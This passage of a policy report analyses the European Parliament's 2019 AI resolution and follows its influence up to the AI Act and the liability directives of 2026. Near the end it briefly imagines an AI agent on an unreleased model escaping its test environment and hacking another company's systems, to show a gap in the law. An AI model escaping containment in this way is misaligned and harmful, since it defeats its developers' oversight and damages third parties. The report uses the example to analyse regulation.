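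Publication could also help people game an algorithm (paragraph 167). For example, if a tax office revealed the threshold above which it checks returns, cheats could stay just below it. Publication would also expose trade secrets, which would discourage companies from writing new code (paragraph 169).

The draft had confused these points. It said that disclosure would not reveal bias, but supported this with an example of gaming, in which site owners had used hidden text to trick PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages. Fox and Kaili both cut the example, and Fox put gaming in a separate clause.

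Parliament wants meaningful explanations for non-technical people (paragraph 161), a traceable history of each model (paragraph 174) and continuous monitoring for bias (paragraph 171). Since even a well-explained system may be unreliable or unfair, it also calls for impact assessments, audits and certification (paragraph 170). This is the best-argued part of the resolution. An auditor can run thousands of test cases through a program and compare the results for men and women. An applicant would learn more from that comparison than from the program's code.

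Fox had proposed a clause acknowledging that developers may lose accuracy if they must reject solutions that nobody can explain, and he wanted expert groups to find the right balance. The final text requires explainability throughout and never mentions this difficult trade-off. Most people would probably accept a slightly worse prediction about a loan in return for a reason they can challenge, but many would not make the same trade for a cancer scan.

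The call to publish publicly funded algorithms as open source (paragraph 67) fits badly with all this. The clause began in an amendment that Parltrack lists under a committee opinion, apparently the civil liberties committee's, and its stated purpose is to include the public in the development of AI. Public funding weakens the worry about trade secrets, but not the worry about gaming. If the EU helped to pay for a program that detects subsidy fraud, paragraph 67 would let fraudsters read its code. An exception for such cases would have solved the problem.

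### Consent for everything

Parliament does not want AI applications to use data "collected from various sources" without the consent of the people concerned (paragraph 141), and it says developers "should always have" consent (paragraph 129). The GDPR is less strict, because consent is only one of its six legal grounds for using personal data. The others are a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of somebody's life, a public task and a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not outweigh. A bank that uses AI to detect stolen cards usually relies on one of these other grounds, but under paragraph 129 it would need consent from everyone whose purchases it analyses, including anyone using a stolen card.

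Careless editing made paragraph 129 stricter than its author, Kaili, intended. Kaili had written that developers should not make people identifiable "aside from exceptional circumstances", and then only with consent. The adopted text drops the exception but keeps the consent requirement, so developers may never make people identifiable but must still always get their consent. It is unclear whom developers should ask if the data identify nobody. Designers must also remove data from any dataset on request, but deleting a record does not undo what a model has already learned from it.

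In paragraph 177, Parliament recalls that under the GDPR the use of personal data for statistical purposes, "including AI training", may only produce aggregate data that nobody can re-apply to individuals. Read literally, this would let a hospital train a model on patients' records but not use it to advise on a patient. This does not fit the first half of the resolution, where Parliament complains that organisations share far too little data, or the paragraphs on automated decisions, which assume that organisations apply models to individuals.

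### Liability and ethics

On liability, Parliament welcomes a Commission expert group (paragraph 131) and regrets that no legislative proposal came during the parliamentary term (paragraph 132), but it proposes no rule of its own. The basic choice is between fault-based liability, where an injured person is compensated only if somebody was careless, and strict liability, where carelessness does not matter. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian after an unforeseeable software error, she is compensated only under strict liability.

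Paragraph 133 holds "AI engineers or the companies employing them" accountable for effects on health, society and the environment, including for future generations. It leaves open whether the engineer or the employer is responsible, which matters greatly to salaried engineers, and future generations cannot bring claims themselves. Paragraph 123 adds that humans must always be ultimately responsible for decisions, which could point to the user instead. A later resolution made operators of lower-risk systems liable unless they can prove that they were not at fault, according to Parltrack's summary.

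On ethics, Parliament recommends voluntary commitments, including a charter of best practice for companies and experts (paragraph 139). It also wants wide use of the guidelines that the Commission's High-Level Expert Group was writing (paragraph 144), and recommends national ethics monitoring bodies and company ethics boards (paragraph 148). The framework rests on four principles familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice (paragraph 147). Parliament then lists more than a dozen principles, repeating autonomy and justice, and doesn't rank them. A care robot that stops a confused patient from leaving the house may protect her but override her wishes, and the list doesn't help to decide whether the robot should stop her. Parliament nonetheless wants the Commission to promote EU ethical principles worldwide (paragraph 191).

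Paragraph 145, by Algirdas Saudargas, asks the Commission to propose regulation if voluntary guidelines turn out not to be enough. The request was sensible, since the companies that follow voluntary guidelines are mainly those that would have behaved well anyway. But it sets no deadline, and it tests the guidelines only by whether AI creates "economic and social divides". That test is oddly narrow, because guidelines could pass it even if companies ignored them on safety or privacy.

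### The proposed agency

The boldest proposal is Kaili's European regulatory agency, which Parliament wants the Commission and the member states to consider creating (paragraph 187). It would:

- draw up a matrix that classifies types of algorithm and fields of use by the harm they could do to citizens
- investigate algorithmic systems when somebody, such as a whistle-blower, gives it reason to suspect an infringement of human rights
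- advise other regulators on algorithms in their own fields
- help people to claim damages, by giving those who do not know legal procedures a contact point
- audit the impact assessments of high-impact systems, and approve or reject their use in highly sensitive or safety-critical fields
- investigate suspected violations in single decisions and in statistical patterns, after complaints or on evidence from whistle-blowers, journalists or independent researchers

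The two investigative tasks overlap almost entirely. The power to reject stands out because the agency could stop a use before it harmed anyone, much as a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market.

Parliament gives private health care as an example of where this power could apply. Suppose a private clinic wants an algorithm to decide which patients get heart scans first. The clinic would start by using the matrix to classify the algorithm's risk. A spreadsheet that sorts patients by referral date might count as low-risk even in medicine, but a program trained on old records to predict who needs a scan soonest would probably fall into the highest risk class.

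The clinic then carries out its impact assessment and discovers that staff used to mark patients as urgent after they had phoned several times, so the program has learned to favour people who phone. Shift workers and patients who speak the language poorly end up lower on the list.

The assessment goes to the agency, which could keep it confidential under a non-disclosure agreement to protect trade secrets. For public bodies, Parliament envisages public disclosure in stages. The drawback of confidentiality here is that a patients' group might have noticed the problem with the phone calls sooner than an auditor in another country.

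The agency rejects the program. The clinic retrains it on what doctors found in earlier scans and applies again, and the agency has to decide what counts as fair. In paragraph 177, Parliament wants training on representative data "in order to achieve statistical parity", which in machine learning means that each group gets the favourable result equally often. But if 30% of patients over 70 need an urgent scan and 10% of those under 50 do, giving both groups urgent scans at the same rate would put some healthier young people ahead of sicker old ones. Representative data would reproduce the difference in need, so it would not produce parity. A sensible auditor would ignore the phrase and check whether equally ill patients wait equally long. The agency approves the new version. Parliament does not mention conditional approval, a time limit or an appeal for the clinic.

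A year later, a woman who has waited eleven weeks complains. The agency's contact point explains the procedure, and its investigators examine her case and the pattern across all patients. Even if they find that the program underrates symptoms more common in women, paragraph 187 gives the agency no power to fine the clinic, suspend the program or award compensation. She would have to sue, and the best evidence might be in the assessment the agency had promised to keep secret.

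### Whether the agency needs the general law

An agency needs a legal basis to forbid a clinic from using a program. That legal basis would have to define what counts as an algorithmic system, a high impact and a sensitive field, and set one procedure for clinics, banks and airports. It would come very close to the comprehensive law discussed in paragraph 116. The assessment in paragraph 154 raises the same problem because it also applies in every sector.

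Paragraphs 116 and 187 don't strictly contradict each other. In paragraph 116 Parliament urged caution about a general law on AI but didn't oppose one, and in paragraph 187 it asked the Commission and the member states only to "consider" an agency. A short general law could set up the agency and leave the standards for each field to sector rules. But the two paragraphs gave the Commission no clear direction, because it could cite paragraph 116 to justify doing nothing or paragraph 187 to justify building a large new authority.

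The agency would have shared oversight with several other bodies. Parliament wants a larger role for data protection authorities (paragraph 159), product safety checks by market surveillance authorities (paragraph 135) and the national ethics bodies already mentioned. The clinic might have to deal with all of them, even though Parliament warns against "costly double structures" in paragraph 186.

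### Unpredictable and self-modifying systems

Three paragraphs come close to what researchers now call AI safety. In paragraph 151, Parliament stresses that it is hard to predict the behaviour of many complex AI systems and what will emerge when several interact. For example, two pricing programs that respond to each other can push a price far above anything their owners intended. Parliament asks the Commission to evaluate whether AI-enabled decisions need specific rules. Fox and Saudargas proposed the clause in nearly identical words. According to Parltrack, Saudargas meant it to replace a much more relaxed sentence in the draft, which said that AI would remain useful as long as it made fewer errors than humans.

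Under paragraph 155, systems that learn by themselves or even "self-modify" should be subject to "robust principles". Kaili had written "robust conceptual laws or principles", but the final text omits the laws. The only principle that follows is that AI must not keep or disclose confidential information without approval. That rule concerns privacy and does not address programs that change their own behaviour. Such a program would also undermine the agency's approval, since the clinic might soon be running something different from what the auditors had seen. Regular testing (paragraph 180) would help, but Parliament does not require a new approval after a change.

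In the third clause, paragraph 24, Parliament recommends that where research carries unavoidable risks, the danger to people should be no greater than in ordinary life. This is a demanding standard, but Parliament does not explain how to measure the risk of a new kind of system against it.

Parliament says that humans must remain responsible and that people should be able to control and verify automated decisions (recital W), but it does not discuss the loss of human control as a separate risk or consider what would happen if it occurred. Kaili's "switch-off" button would at least have raised the question. So would an amendment to the environment committee's opinion, recorded by Parltrack, that called for "backup systems" and a funded unit to research the risks of AI. Neither is in the adopted text, and paragraph 116 mentions "general artificial intelligence" only as a reason to be careful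 about making a law.

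## What became of the recommendations, 2019 to 2026

The resolution was not binding, so its influence can show only in what other institutions did afterwards. A citation in a later document shows at least that its drafters knew of the resolution. A later law that makes the same demand is weaker evidence, since two institutions can have the same idea independently. Proving that the resolution caused a change would require more, such as an official's statement that the Commission acted because Parliament had asked, or distinctive wording from the resolution that reappears in the new text.

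### The Commission's first answers

The Commission gave its first answer the evening before the vote. According to Parliament's debate record, Commissioner Karmenu Vella praised the report's treatment of funding, skills and ethics, but did not mention the proposed agency or the caution about a comprehensive law. He answered the complaint that no liability proposal had come by saying that the substance was "very complex", and promised a report on gaps in the safety and liability rules by early summer. Parltrack also lists a written response, SP(2019)327. The Commission routinely answers Parliament's resolutions, so replying doesn't show that it accepted any of the 193 paragraphs.

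The High-Level Expert Group published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, as Vella had promised. The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. All seven have some counterpart in the resolution, but the group had published a draft in December 2018, before Parliament adopted the resolution, so the overlap is weak evidence that the resolution influenced the guidelines. The final guidelines moved away from the resolution on one point, dropping the draft's principle of doing good, which is the first of the four principles in paragraph 147 of the resolution.

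The European Commission published its liability report on 19 February 2020, about eight months late. The *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrases "broader implications" and "potential gaps", as Vella had, so this was clearly the paper he had promised. But it traces its origin to the Commission's communication of April 2018, ten months before the resolution, so the work was already under way when Parliament complained about the delay.

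The report explained that under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, victims had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. It was unclear whether software sold on its own counted as a product, and finding a defect in an opaque program could cost more than a victim could afford. The Commission asked for views on strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for AI such as delivery robots that exposes the public to particular risks. It was considering a lighter burden of proof for claims involving other AI.

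### The White Paper

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed". General product safety law did not cover services, which left out much of what AI does in health or finance. It also focused on products at the time of sale, although software can change afterwards. National governments were also taking different approaches. Malta had a voluntary certification system, Denmark was trying out a data ethics seal, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission wanted five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban.

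The White Paper also comes close to providing the review Parliament had requested in paragraph 145 of whether voluntary guidelines were enough. More than 350 organisations had tested the expert group's checklist in the second half of 2019. The Commission concluded from their feedback that in many sectors the law did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

Yet the White Paper cited the Commission's expert group and Ursula von der Leyen's political guidelines, not any resolution of Parliament. Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission President, and that promise explains the White Paper better than a paragraph in a resolution of the previous Parliament does.

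The Commission's plan for a general law kept part of the sectoral approach of paragraph 116. Under its proposed test, a use of AI would normally count as high-risk, and so need strict rules, only if both the sector and the particular use carried significant risks. Health care was a risky sector, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system would not normally justify legislation. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would count as high-risk in any sector.

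### How Parliament changed its mind

Algirdas Saudargas had predicted that the next Parliament would return to AI more than once. It did so exactly a year after the 2019 vote, when members adopted, by show of hands, a resolution on automated decisions (Agence Europe, *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence*, 2020).

The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on automated decision-making processes* (2020) lists the 2019 resolution first among earlier texts, but the shared wording is better evidence of a connection. In paragraph 123 of the 2019 resolution, Parliament wrote that humans must always be ultimately responsible for decisions in "the medical, legal and accounting professions". The motion repeats that phrase, adds banking, and adds that humans must be able to overrule the decision, which the 2019 resolution had left open. The 2019 resolution, or the committee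 work behind it, very probably shaped the motion, though this influence was only on another non-binding resolution.

The motion stayed close to the 2019 position on legislation. It called for a risk-based approach, but mostly through changes to existing laws on machinery, toys, radio equipment and product liability.

Eight months later, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a new law. Its resolution, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), called for a "comprehensive regulatory framework" and passed on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions.

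The legal affairs committee had given its reasons in the text it sent to plenary, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which also cites the 2019 resolution. The committee still thought that the variety of AI made a single solution difficult, the argument of paragraph 116, but it concluded that the law should concentrate on high-risk uses and leave sector rules in place. One law could then cover both a spam filter and a recruitment program while imposing different duties for each.

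The committee also no longer believed that voluntary ethical principles were enough. It called the expert group's principles a good starting point but said they could not ensure that developers act fairly. It thought ethical principles work only if they are also written into law and somebody is responsible for checking compliance.

Voters had also elected a new Parliament in May 2019, and the legal affairs committee now led instead of the industry committee. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* noted from the Commission's work programme that the Commission was already heading towards legislation. But unlike the 2019 resolution, Parliament's new request was made under Article 225, and von der Leyen had promised to answer such requests with a legislative act.

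Parliament also dropped its proposal for a single European regulator. It now wanted an independent supervisory body in each member state, coordinated at EU level. These bodies, rather than a European agency, would assess high-risk systems, approve or reject them, and issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance".

The 2019 resolution remained a reference for economic policy. In an answer to citizens' questions about AI, the European Parliament misdated it to February 2020 and summarised only its points on jobs, working conditions and promising sectors. In May 2022, members adopted another broad resolution, on AI in a digital age, by 495 votes to 34 with 102 abstentions (IEU Monitoring, 2022). They again stressed AI's potential to complement human labour and warned that the EU had fallen behind.

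### The AI Act beside the 2019 demands

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The Act became law in 2024. The table compares the Act's articles with the 2019 demands.

| 2019 paragraph | What Parliament wanted | What the AI Act contains |
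|---|---|---|
| 116 | Caution about a comprehensive law | One law for all sectors, though cars and aircraft stay mainly under their own rules |
| 12, 69 | Protection from the ranking of citizens | Ban on harmful social scoring by public and private bodies (Article 5) |
| 13 | "Great concern" about emotional surveillance | Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5) |
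| 32 | Regulatory sandboxes for AI | At least one in every member state (Article 57) |
| 153 | Rights to know, to appeal and to redress | Notice, complaint and explanation for listed high-risk uses (Articles 26, 85 and 86) |
| 154 | Impact assessment before almost any use in decisions | Assessment by some users of some high-risk systems (Article 27) |
| 178 | Makers of deepfakes to disclose them | Disclosure, with a lighter duty for satire and fiction (Article 50) |
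| 187 | A European regulatory agency to consider | National authorities, and an AI Office inside the Commission (Articles 64 and 70) |

The Act is stronger than the resolution on bans. The Commission had proposed to forbid social scoring only by public authorities, and Parliament and the Council extended the ban to companies. A landlord may check whether a tenant pays the rent on time, but may not reject her because of an AI score based on unrelated behaviour, such as her record as a student. The ban on emotion recognition is narrower than Parliament's concern in paragraph 13 of the resolution, which covered governments as well as employers. A call centre may not use software to infer from employees' voices whether they are bored, but police and border guards may use such systems under the high-risk rules.

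The Act only partly matches the resolution on the rights of people affected by a decision. Like paragraph 153, it covers decisions that AI merely assists. Those affected can ask for an explanation and complain to an authority, but they have no general right to appeal, that is, to have somebody reconsider the decision.

The Act settles what paragraph 32 left open about sandboxes. National authorities run them, and a firm that follows their guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it is still liable for any damage it causes.

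None of this shows that the 2019 resolution shaped the AI Act. Recital 8 states that the Act protects ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament", but its footnote cites the October 2020 resolution. The recitals do not cite the 2019 resolution, though recital 27 refers to the expert group's guidelines.

Eva Kaili proposed an amendment calling for a "switch-off" button and a recorder in AI products, but it was rejected. The European Commission later suggested a stop button for driverless cars in its White Paper, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs (Article 12) and to let human overseers stop them, for example with a button (Article 14). The Act resembles this rejected amendment about as closely as it resembles many that the resolution included, so similarity alone is weak evidence that the resolution influenced the law.

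### The clinic under the AI Act

The program that the private clinic wanted for deciding which patients get heart scans first would probably be a medical device. If the device rules require an outside check, the program is high-risk under the Act, and a certification body must examine it before the maker can sell it. This is prior approval, as in paragraph 187, but unlike the proposed agency's review, it covers the product rather than the clinic's plan for using it.

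The clinic might not have to carry out an assessment. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Even for them, it covers only uses listed in an annex to the Act. That list includes the triage of emergency patients, but a program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not covered. Where Article 27 applies, the user sends the results to an authority, which does not have to approve them.

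The woman who waited eleven weeks could complain to a national authority that, unlike the proposed agency, can order corrections, take the program off the market and impose fines. But authorities in different countries could handle patients' complaints differently, which a single European agency might have prevented.

The AI Office's main job is instead to supervise general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. It is less independent than an agency would have been because it is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI companies.

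### Liability: one law adopted, one withdrawn

In October 2020 Parliament also asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The legal affairs committee had backed this by 23 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*. In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed a new Product Liability Directive for makers and a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault.

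The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, nearly eight years after Parliament regretted the delay in updating the liability rules. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. These changes address the main problems identified in the European Commission's 2020 liability report. According to that report, the Commission had evaluated the old directive in 2018, so this reform also began before the resolution.

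The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove that someone's negligence was the cause. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still decides how much a doctor or hospital must pay when the doctor wrongly trusts a program. Paragraph 77 of the resolution had asked for a framework to divide liability between the doctor, the hospital and the program's maker, but the new Product Liability Directive covers only the maker's share.

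### Money, sectors and chips

The €2.5 billion for AI that Parliament had welcomed shrank to about €2.1 billion when the EU adopted the Digital Europe programme in 2021. The Commission never launched the research flagship in paragraph 22, because it abandoned its plans for new flagships in 2019.

Larger sums soon appeared in EU plans, but they combined public and private money. The European Commission's White Paper repeated the aim of attracting over €20 billion a year, a figure the 2019 resolution had omitted. The 2021 revision of the Coordinated Plan kept that aim and added climate, robotics and law enforcement to sectors such as health, transport, agriculture and public services.

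In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion. €20 billion of this was for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The gigafactories would cost eight times the sum that Parliament welcomed in 2019.

In paragraph 103, Parliament called for European data centres, cloud systems and chips, and the gigafactories are close to that. But the rise of large language models after 2022 is a more likely cause than the resolution, because it made computing power scarce and Europe's dependence on American suppliers obvious.

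The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 offers about €1 billion to bring AI into ten groups of industries and the public sector. The list includes manufacturing, which had no chapter in the 2019 resolution, and defence, although Parliament had asked in paragraph 27 for no EU money to go to weaponised AI. The European Defence Fund, set up in 2021, can pay for military AI but not for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control, a much narrower exclusion than Parliament had requested.

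The other half of paragraph 27, which opposed funding companies that research artificial consciousness, had even less effect. In 2021 the European Innovation Council, which funds early-stage technology for the EU, opened a call for proposals, "Awareness Inside", for research on awareness, including in technological systems.

### The law in December 2026

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but its rules for high-risk systems may be delayed. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses listed in the annex, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the regulated products, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The heart-scan program would then come under the rules more than nine years after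 Parliament proposed an agency to check it.

The rules for general-purpose models, which have no counterpart in the 2019 resolution, have moved faster. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, which Parliament had not discussed. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

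These powers may not cover laboratory accidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If an AI agent running on an unreleased model escaped its developer's test environment and hacked another company's systems, the developer could argue that the Act did not apply. Such a case would fall under paragraph 24, which calls for AI research to expose people to no more danger than ordinary life does, but the resolution is not binding.
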